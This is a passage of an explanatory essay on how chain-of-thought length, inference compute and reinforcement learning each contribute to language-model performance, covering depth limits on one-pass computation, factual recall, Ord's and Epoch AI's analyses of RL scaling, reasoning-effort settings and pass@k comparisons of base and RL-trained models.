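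He and colleagues trained small transformers with a chain, and these solved every list of up to 128 permutations. When the finished chain was replaced with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. They also trained networks without a chain, but with the correct running result as a target at every position. Networks with two layers could track the result through about 8 permutations, those with four layers through about 30, and those with eight layers through about 110. Longer lists did not change those numbers much.

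Another experiment by He and colleagues is weaker evidence that a chain must grow with the input than they take it to be. They trained models to write only every second running result, or every third and so on, and all of these models stayed at chance. But the models had four layers, enough to track about 30 permutations in one pass under the other kind of training, so composing two at a time can't have exceeded their depth. Training must have failed to find weights that could do it.

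### Why parallel attempts add no depth

A hundred immediate answers from the same model amount to a hundred shallow circuits run in parallel. If a shallow procedure then picks one of the answers, the whole system is still a shallow circuit, only wider. If the attempts include written reasoning, the system is only as deep as the longest chain of reasoning among them.

Repeated sampling may still find the right answer by luck. With 120 possible rows of balls, a hundred random guesses include the right one 57% of the time, by the pass@k formula. But something then has to pick out the right guess, and checking a row takes the same composition as finding it. He and colleagues make the general point that a shallow verifier would also give a shallow solver, which here could test all 120 rows at once. A filled-in Sudoku grid is easier to check, since every row, column and box can be checked separately,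 but for a hard puzzle the chance of guessing the whole grid is negligible.

In principle, parallel computation can replace a chain of reasoning tokens, and Li and colleagues' proof shows how much is needed. If each token has two possible values, a chain of T tokens can take 2ᵀ forms. A wide enough circuit could check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written next. Ten tokens would require 1,024 branches, which is feasible, and this is why a chain of logarithmic length adds so little. A hundred tokens would require about 10³⁰ branches. Each further token doubles the parallel compute needed to replace the chain, so even two forms of inference compute don't trade off at a fixed rate.

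### Deeper networks and shortcuts

But developers build bigger networks, and real questions have a limited length. For any length, some network is deep enough to compose the permutations in one pass. In principle, a single layer could store the answer to every possible list in its weights and look it up, though there are more lists of 19 permutations than arrangements of stones on a 9×9 Hex board.

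Adding layers is a more realistic way than lookup to compose longer lists of permutations in one pass, but training compute increases depth slowly. With ten times the training compute, a Chinchilla-optimal model has about three times the parameters but only about 1.5 times the layers, if depth and width grow in proportion. In He and colleagues' small networks, doubling the layers let the network track nearly four times as many permutations. If large models followed the same pattern, which is a big extrapolation, ten times the training compute would roughly double the length of list that one pass can handle. With ten times as many reasoning tokens, a model can handle a list ten times as long.

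The theorems also limit distillation. He and colleagues point out that a model trained to absorb its chain of thought still answers in one pass, so the same ceiling applies to it, whatever it trained on. This is the kind of argument that the strictest test asks for, because it covers every training method, including ones nobody has invented. But the ceiling belongs to a network of a given depth. For a family of networks that may grow, it becomes a steep price instead, and for problems like Rule 110 the price is presumably far steeper than for the five balls. (Architectures that repeat their layers can add depth without writing tokens, but they too spend the extra compute at use.)

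A trained network may not need intermediate steps for many questions that people answer in steps, because it can recognise a pattern or recall an answer it has seen. How much ordinary work allows such shortcuts is an empirical question.

### How much models can do without reasoning tokens

Many exam questions need little or no written reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limited ordinary chat models to answers of at most 32 tokens. The models still scored 68–95% on MMLU and ARC, two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test academic knowledge and school science.

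In competition mathematics, by contrast, reasoning models relied heavily on their chains of thought. He et al. let four open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish their chains, then replaced the chains with filler and forced the models to answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder American school competition. Larger models solved more of MATH-500 without a chain, but the share of problems that each model could solve only with a chain was about the same across model sizes.

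He and colleagues also cut the chains short. Given the first half of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B got 33% of the AIME problems right, and the correct answer already appeared in that half for 38% of them. The two percentages were similarly close at a quarter and three quarters of the chain. The model evidently could not finish the remaining reasoning in one pass. When the chain was complete, shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, since the model only had to find the sentence that stated the answer.

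These results don't prove that the mathematics problems are beyond a single pass in the sense of the theorems, because nobody knows how well a model could do on them in one pass. The models were also trained to write long reasoning before answering, and a model of the same size trained to answer directly might do better than they did when interrupted.

The practical limit can be far below the theoretical one, as He and colleagues' test of permutations on open-weight models shows. They described an object and a series of rotations in words and asked for the object's final orientation. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3% at any length. Four rotations are far too few to exhaust the depth of a 32-billion-parameter network, since a four-layer network can learn to keep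 track of 30. The models did just as badly on versions of the task with a known shortcut, so the main thing they lacked was training for this task, not depth.

Other tests found the same sharp difference at short lengths. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025), models followed rules for moving from one state to another. Their performance collapsed when a single prompt asked for two actions in a row, and improved greatly once they could write down the state in between. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had models repeatedly look up a value and combine it with a running result. Models could do only a few steps in one turn without a chain of thought, but with reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. The differences between these models, all from 2025, suggest that using a long chain reliably also depends heavily on training.

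### Combining two facts in one pass

Models often fail at two-step questions when they have to answer immediately, even though two steps should be well within the depth of any large model. To answer "In which country was the author of this novel born?", a model must recall the author's name, then use it to recall the country. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models failed such questions even though they could recall each fact separately. In some cases the network had found the correct intermediate name, but its later layers did not use it.

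Successes are hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the two facts combined in its training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this problem by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one learned from ordinary text. Models can therefore sometimes take both steps internally, but knowing both facts doesn't ensure that they can.

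Having both facts in the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and gave them seven short sentences. Three gave a person's birth year, three said that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the last asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years scores 33%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. No other model reliably beat guessing.

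The networks had enough depth for these tasks, so the theorems can't explain the failures. The cause must be how ordinary pretraining teaches a network to use its layers. Training could therefore improve these results more than the theorems alone suggest, at least for short chains of steps. Part of today's gap between answering with and without reasoning could then be closed without extra inference.

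### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

Inference compute is limited too, because reasoning cannot find a fact if neither the weights nor the prompt contains any information about it. Suppose someone was born in one of 50 years, all equally likely given everything the model has access to. Any answer then has a 2% chance of being right, whether the model reasons for ten tokens or ten million. The model could list all 50 years, but it would have no way to tell which one is right. By contrast, the product of two large numbers follows from the question, so a model can work it out without ever having seen it.

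This argument doesn't depend on a conjecture from complexity theory, but the limit concerns information more than compute. If the training text didn't contain the missing fact, ten times the training compute wouldn't supply it either. Pretraining lets a model take in trillions of tokens in advance, far more than fit in a prompt.

Reasoning can help a model recall facts it has already stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked mostly simple questions about single facts, without access to search, and sampled up to 100 answers to each. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened with more attempts. On one set, it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score in some cases. The models therefore had some correct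 answers stored in their weights that they almost never produced without reasoning, even over many attempts.

A model can also guess a right answer in a hundred attempts, which is one reason to choose questions with many possible answers, as Gekhman and colleagues did for one of their sets. Accuracy on a single attempt rose too. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions.

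*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) looked only at facts that models had stored and found that thinking helped most where recall without thinking was worst. Thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular ones by 11.3. GPT-5 gained 19 points on questions that asked for a fact in reverse and 12 on direct questions.

### Why reasoning helps recall

Gekhman and colleagues tested how reasoning could help with a question that has no steps by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This filler raised first-attempt accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 20.6% to 26.2%. Part of the gain might have come from being in reasoning mode, but one copy of the phrase helped less than many, so the extra tokens also contributed. The benefit increased with length up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined, and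 never quite matched that of real reasoning.

The benefit from filler is new, or at least newly detectable. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common question-answering and mathematics tests. The benefit is also consistent with filler's failure to help in the permutation experiments. When text is fixed in advance, the network can process all of it in parallel, so filler adds width but no depth. Recalling a fact seems to benefit from width, while composing permutations needs depth.

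The content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list. The list helped more than filler of similar length, even with reasoning switched off. In one example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but could after listing the first nine.

The same mechanism can mislead the model when it invents the intermediate facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model answered correctly 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this gap probably arises because hard questions cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts with correct facts would have raised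 accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

Training can also improve retrieval. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding an instruction to think step by step improved GPT-OSS-20B's recall by a little over one percentage point on two sets of questions. The reasoning models in the study were therefore not retrieving as well as they could by default, and RL improved their retrieval. Training made the tokens they write more useful, but the gain still depends on writing those tokens at each use.

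Longer reasoning isn't always better. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reached a negative conclusion about giving models more inference compute for factual questions. This need not contradict Gekhman and colleagues, who mainly compared some reasoning with none. Once a model has brought up the related facts it knows, more tokens mostly give it more chances to invent others.

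### What search tools change

A search tool removes the limit set by missing facts by putting those facts in the prompt. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, checked the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning by asking the same model, now with web search, whether each one was true. In a small human check, nearly all of its verdicts were right, excluding cases where it declined to judge. With the same weights, the model could identify errors it had made without search.

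The information still has to exist somewhere the search tool can reach, and the model has to process it every time. For a model with 10¹² parameters, processing a 5,000-token page takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP. Storing a fact in the weights avoids this computation, so storage makes most sense for facts that many questions need, and search for facts that few questions need. Search can also require sequential steps, because a model often has to process one page before it can determine what to search for next.

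## OpenAI's reasoning models: how much of the gain is paid for at each use

A pretrained model doesn't automatically make good use of a long chain of thought, so OpenAI used RL to train o1 to do so. Its higher scores could come from better weights, which OpenAI only has to train once, or from longer answers, which take more compute at every use.

### The two o1 charts

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, has two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME problems with one attempt per problem. The left chart plots accuracy against the compute OpenAI had used for RL by that point in training, and the right chart plots it against the compute o1 used to answer. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and the points in each chart lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points.

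The announcement also reported scores on the 2024 AIME. GPT-4o, probably the model from which OpenAI developed o1, solved 9.3% of the problems with one attempt each, and o1 solved 74.4%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83.3%, and using a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

### What remains at equal length

Separating the effect of better weights from the effect of longer answers requires a reasoning model, the model it came from, and the length of both models' answers. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and assumes that Anthropic built it by further training the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

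Ord plotted scores against the average number of tokens the models wrote, on a logarithmic axis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested with several limits on its reasoning, and its points fell near a straight line. The older model had one point, slightly below the short end of the line. The vertical distance from that point to the line is the gain at equal length, and the rise from there along the line to the longest answers is the gain that needs more tokens.

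| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems in the style of AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers were about 30 times as long as the older model's on MATH level 5 and more than 10 times as long on GPQA Diamond.

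Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line can't fit them at every length. On the mock AIME, where the older model scored close to zero, Ord also considered S-curves, and the gain from longer answers was still much larger than the gain at equal length. If Anthropic made other improvements between the two models, the gain at equal length includes them, and RL contributed even less. A bigger limitation is that the analysis covers only one pair of models on three sets of questions with definite answers.

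### Why another analysis found an even split

Ord took his data from Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who reached a different conclusion in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. They fitted an S-curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within one family of models, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the ordinary model's pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Their central estimate for early reasoning models was around 10 times, within a range of 1 to 100.

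Ho and Berg split this gain using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. They credited training with the improvement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking over the older model, and inference with the further improvement from turning thinking on. The two contributions were roughly equal. Since these gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means about 3.2 times from each.

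Even with thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, as Ho and Berg pointed out, so part of the gain they attributed to training came from inference. Ord's line for MATH level 5 rises by about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so doubling the length adds nearly 6 points, about as much as the whole gain at equal length. A comparison that ignored the doubling would attribute about 12 of the 34 points to training instead of 6.

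The two analyses also use different units (percentage points and equivalent pretraining compute), so their percentages needn't agree. Ord's comparison at equal length better shows how much of the gain users pay for at each use.

### Why 100 times more inference matched 10,000 times more RL

Ord's split covers the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) uses OpenAI's o1 charts to examine the effect of further RL. The charts originally had no numbers on their horizontal axes, but a later labelled version confirmed that each covers a factor of about 100 in compute. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute.

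The inference line rises by 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the RL line by about 16.5. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so RL needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. Matching the 60-point gain from 100 times more inference compute then takes 10,000 times more RL compute. This result is sensitive to small errors in reading the charts. If the RL slope is 16.5 rather than 15, the same gain takes about 4,300 times more RL compute.

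Ord checked the ratio in three ways. The first uses a chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model. It shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, the first three for o1 and the last for o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase. The other two checks compare finished models. With about ten times the RL compute, o3 needed about a third of o1's tokens to reach the same score, close to the factor of 3.2 that Ord's ratio predicts. GPT-5 in turn needed about a third of o3's tokens on two benchmarks. The GPT-5 comparison is weak support, because OpenAI hasn't published how much RL GPT-5 received, and the ratio fits only if it was about ten times as much as o3 received.

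The RL chart also doesn't show how long o1's answers were at each point in training. Models often write longer answers as RL proceeds. If o1's answers tripled in length over the range of the chart, the inference slope implies that length alone would account for about 14 of the 33 points gained. The 10,000-fold figure would then overstate what RL achieves without extra inference.

Longer answers could also help explain why the RL line is so shallow. Suppose that answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps. The compute used then grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute pays for only 10 times more steps. Accuracy that rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps would rise half as fast with the logarithm of compute. (Another possible reason, that RL gives a model little information per FLOP, comes up in the section on reinforcement pretraining.)

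The estimates behind Ord's 0.7 rule imply that 100 times more pretraining gives about the same gain as 1,000 times more inference. Ord combined them with his ratio and calculated that this gain would take 1,000,000 times more RL. If the ratio of the slopes is 1.8 instead of 2, the figure falls to around 300,000. The calculation also applies rates measured mainly in Hex to language models, so even its order of magnitude is doubtful.

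### When more RL is worth its cost

Poor returns on RL mattered little at first because RL used so little compute. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises total training compute by only 9%. Once RL takes as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI presented with its model Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached that point. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to it.

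Suppose that ten times more RL lets a model reach the same accuracy with 3.2 times fewer tokens, which cuts inference compute by 68%. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the savings match the extra training compute once the model without the extra RL would have used about 13% of its pretraining compute on inference. If RL starts at 100%, that threshold rises to 13 times the pretraining compute. A model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens and generating the 100 billion tokens a day that Altman mentioned would reach the first threshold in about 40 days and the second in about 11 years.

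Growth in RL compute also has to slow once RL becomes a large part of training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) projected that the growth rate would fall to that of overall training compute, about fourfold a year. By Ord's ratio, a year of growth at that rate gives only the same gain as doubling the number of reasoning tokens. Ord concluded that one or two more jumps were possible from RL that uses little compute, and that later gains from this approach would depend mostly on more inference.

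### Whether the cost lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replied to Ord. It accepted that the gains from RL come largely with longer outputs, and that extra inference is usually more efficient than extra RL on tasks a model can already solve with enough inference. But it argued that a given level of capability soon becomes much cheaper.

On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated that such costs generally fall very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated the same range for the price of a given score on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software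 benchmarks, using prices collected by Epoch AI and by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

These are price declines, which can come from competition and cheaper hardware as well as from using less compute. But some of the reduction comes from moving work into training. Developers distil larger models into smaller ones and train models to reason more concisely, as Epoch AI says Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI acknowledges that the trend may slow, since very small models probably can't have strong general abilities. It also acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models, which tend to be more brittle.

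This is consistent with Ord's split, which gives the share of a new model's advantage that depends on longer answers at release. The falling cost affects how long that level of capability stays expensive to use. People who want the best available model still pay for long reasoning, and they may need more of it with each new model.

Epoch AI's other objection was that Ord estimated RL slopes from only a few data points, mostly for two early OpenAI models from a time when the company had little reason to use RL compute efficiently. Better algorithms can change the slope. Epoch AI cited another study in which an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used algorithm, though with far less compute than OpenAI used for o1. If o1's RL slope could also be doubled, it would about equal the inference slope, and the 10,000-fold figure would shrink to about 100.

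Comparing released models doesn't settle the matter, because a new model may have a different pretrained network, better data and different software around it, as well as more RL. Ord warned that these other improvements make the contribution of RL look larger than it is. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* (2026) reports an extreme example of the software's effect. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored roughly three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old text that no longer fitted into its context. The weights were the same and the model wrote fewer tokens, so neither training nor more inference explains the improvement.

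### How answers lengthen during RL

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) measured answer length during training, which the o1 charts leave out. Zhang, Guo and colleagues trained a model with 36 billion parameters on competitive programming and tested successive versions on 456 problems. As RL went on, the model wrote more reasoning, and its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of tokens.

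This fits Ord's view but doesn't prove that longer answers caused the improvement, because each version also had different weights, which could have contributed. Zhang and colleagues call the line a regularity of their setup, not a universal law.

They also found two ways to improve it. The first was to train the model to judge whether given programs were correct before it learned to write its own. It then reached about 38% accuracy with roughly 70,000 tokens per answer, whereas a model without this training levelled off at about 33% at the same length. The second was to change how the reward depended on length. Originally, a correct program earned the full reward if the answer stayed within 90,000 tokens, and nothing otherwise. Zhang and colleagues replaced this fixed limit with a random one between 60,000 and 90,000, so the expected reward fell gradually with length. Accuracy then rose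 faster with each increase in tokens. Both results support Epoch AI's point that the returns depend on how developers do RL.

Long answers eventually made further training impractical. At an average of 100,000 tokens per answer, one training step took about four hours on 256 graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues instead used more inference after training, having the model write a program, check it and revise it over several rounds.

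| Average tokens per problem | Method | Accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | One answer | 34% | |
| 160,000 | Repeated checking and revision | 49% | 35 points |
| 500,000 | Up to 16 rounds | 55% | 12 points |
| 7.6 million | 16 parallel attempts, each with up to 16 rounds | 61% | 5 points |

The first few rounds of revision raised accuracy at the same rate as inference compute did in the o1 chart. After 500,000 tokens, more rounds didn't help, and only parallel attempts raised accuracy further, at a much lower rate.

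### Where more effort stops helping

Developers now let users choose how much a model reasons, usually through settings such as low, medium, high and max. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tests models at several of these settings, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as reasoning time increases.

The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles, levelled off after medium effort. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), going from low to medium effort raised its score from 62.2% to 71.7% and its cost from $1.68 to $2.39 per puzzle. High effort cost $2.74 and added only 0.4 points. Its successor, Opus 5, scored 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at max, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). It scored 97.5% at both settings on the easier ARC-AGI-1, which left little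 room for improvement.

A newer model scored well above 72%, so the plateau was a limit of Opus 4.8 rather than of the puzzles. Opus 4.8 apparently could not have matched that score by reasoning for longer. Anthropic hasn't published how much of the improvement came from RL.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, a higher setting does not necessarily mean more inference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the model's scores and the cost of the whole test under two arrangements. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

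| Effort | Score, notes only | Cost | Score, reasoning kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With notes only, maximum effort gave the best score and was also the cheapest. A likely reason is that a model that thinks more before each move finishes the games in fewer moves. From low to max, the score rose by 45 points while the cost fell by about a third, so this isn't a curve of performance against inference compute at all. When Astra kept its reasoning, the setting hardly affected the score. (The dip at low effort has no obvious explanation.)

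On longer professional tasks, too, medium effort can give most of the benefit. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol's best score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of such tasks in 55 fields, was 13.1 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5's. At medium effort, Sol still led by 11.4 points, at about a quarter of Fable 5's estimated cost. OpenAI also said that on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Sol at max effort came within a point of Fable 5 at roughly half the cost. These are OpenAI's own comparisons, but they suggest that the inference needed for a given score depends heavily on the model.

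### Complements, not substitutes

A simple formula describes what RL and inference seem to do together, where R is RL compute and T is the number of reasoning tokens:

$$\text{accuracy} = a(R) + b\,\log_{10} T \quad \text{for } T \le T_{\max}(R)$$

The term a(R) is the part of accuracy that better weights supply at any given length, and b is the gain from ten times more tokens. T_max is the longest reasoning from which the model can benefit. RL raises a, which is a gain paid for once, and it raises T_max, which helps only if someone then pays for the longer reasoning. (It may change b as well, as the random length limit did for Zhang and colleagues.)

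On MATH level 5, Ord's numbers correspond to a 30-fold increase in T_max and a 6-point gain in a. If the older Claude model could not have benefited from longer answers, more tokens alone would have added nothing, RL alone would have added 6 points, and both together would have added 34. The 28 points that Ord attributes to inference would then require both RL and more tokens. Nobody in this exchange tested the older model with answers 30 times as long, so more tokens alone might have added something.

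OpenAI's original results suggest that it is small. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME from 9.3% to 13.4%, far below the 74.4% that o1 reached with a single answer. If RL and inference were substitutes at Ord's rate, 64 times more inference should have been worth about 4,000 times more RL. Majority voting is a weak way to use inference, since parallel answers add no depth and a vote can't pick out a correct answer that few of them share. But GPT-4o had no training in using one long chain of thought instead. (Whether RL teaches models genuinely new solutions or makes existing ones more likely is a separate question, which the chess experiments address.)

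Ord's exchange rate is therefore meaningful only in the middle of the range, where a model can already use more tokens and better weights would let it use fewer. Below the middle, extra tokens help little until RL has taught the model to use them. At T_max, extra tokens no longer help, and further progress requires more training. RL and inference are complements. More of one makes the other more valuable, so a developer who expects heavy inference use has more reason to invest in RL.

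The best training may also depend on how much inference people will use. Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained to write and check programs separately with one trained on the whole cycle of writing, checking and revising. With a single answer, the first model scored 38% and the second 34%. The second caught up at about 2 million tokens per problem, and with the largest budget it led by 61% to 60%, a difference too small to mean much.

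## Chess models: what pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute

OpenAI's results left open whether RL enables a model to find new solutions or makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The answer affects how developers should divide their compute. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, repeated sampling from the base model could produce many of the same solutions, and pretraining would limit which problems the final model can solve.

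### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their RL-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the problems covered mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. With one attempt, the RL-trained models did much better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

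For example, suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%. RL raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 6% and the RL-trained model 40%. The base model moves ahead at 14 attempts, by 51% to 50%, and leads by 93% to 50% at 100 attempts.

Yue and colleagues measured a crossing with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on 2,000 competition math problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others.

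| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

At 256 attempts, the last row is 5.2 points, or about 43 problems, below the first. But in shorter runs with six RL algorithms, three of the algorithms finished level with the base model or very slightly above it. These experiments are stronger evidence that RL added little at 256 attempts than that it must lower the score.

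Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Programming problems, where passing every unit test by luck is very unlikely, showed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once, including all 19 that its RL-trained version solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved all but one of the 20 that the RL-trained model solved.

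RL was still useful in practice. On the Omni-MATH test, giving the base model 256 attempts and a perfect verifier raised its score by 59 points. With RL, the model gained 18 of those points using one attempt and no verifier.

Distillation from a stronger model did extend what a network could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, beat its base model however many attempts each had. The small network could therefore learn to do more than RL had trained it to do. In RL, a model learns only from its own attempts, and Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining keeps those attempts close to familiar patterns. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because Go has far fewer possible moves than language has possible sentences. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would eventually take a language model past its base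 model.

### Whether RL can combine skills

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2025 experiments that suggest the opposite. Yuan and colleagues concluded that RL can combine skills a model already has into new ones. Sun and colleagues found sudden jumps in ability on some problems and complete failure on others.

Later work suggests the outcome depends on whether the model was trained to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. After RL on these pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on ordinary problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability from chains of two parts to chains of three to five, but only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some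 two-part examples. Without those examples, RL did not improve the model, even though it could do each part separately.

RL on separate skills usually didn't teach models to combine them. Models in *OMEGA* (2025) often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after RL, yet mostly failed at problems that needed both. Their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, and that this transfer was easier than the reverse.

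Counting solved problems can miss this kind of learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and tracked the structure of each solution as well as whether it was right. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used structures they had not seen in training, although some lopsided structures remained difficult.

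Whether RL appears to sharpen an old ability or discover a new one also depends on the length of the problem. Suppose RL raises a model's chance of getting each step right from 50% to 90%. On a ten-step problem, its success rate per attempt rises from 0.1% to 35%. The original model would still have had a 22% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts, so RL appears to have sharpened an old ability. On a twenty-step problem, the success rate rises from about one in a million to 12%. The original model would almost never have solved that problem within 256 attempts, so the same improvement per step looks like the discovery of a new ability.

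### Sampling that imitates RL

If RL mainly concentrates probability on answers the base model already favours, a developer could try to get the same effect without training. Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), subtitled "Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think", takes this approach. The idea is to sample whole answers y from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution,

$$p_{\alpha}(y) \propto p(y)^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha > 1$$

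which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

Sharpening the distribution over whole answers differs from picking a likely next token each time. Suppose a model begins with token A 40% of the time and token B 60% of the time. A has only one continuation, while B has six equally likely ones, so each answer beginning with B has a probability of 10%. With α = 4, the answer beginning with A gets 98% of the probability, because 0.4⁴ is far larger than six times 0.1⁴. Sharpening only the choice of first token would instead make B more likely.

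The sampler has to look ahead to find out that A leads to the most likely answer, which takes extra inference at every use. To the extent that this kind of sampling matches RL, RL does that extra work during training so that it doesn't have to be repeated at every use.

### Chess as a testbed

It is hard to establish what an ordinary language model could do before RL, because nobody knows everything in its pretraining text. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by training chess models from scratch, in the same stages as a language model. This let them vary pretraining and RL separately and check every move.

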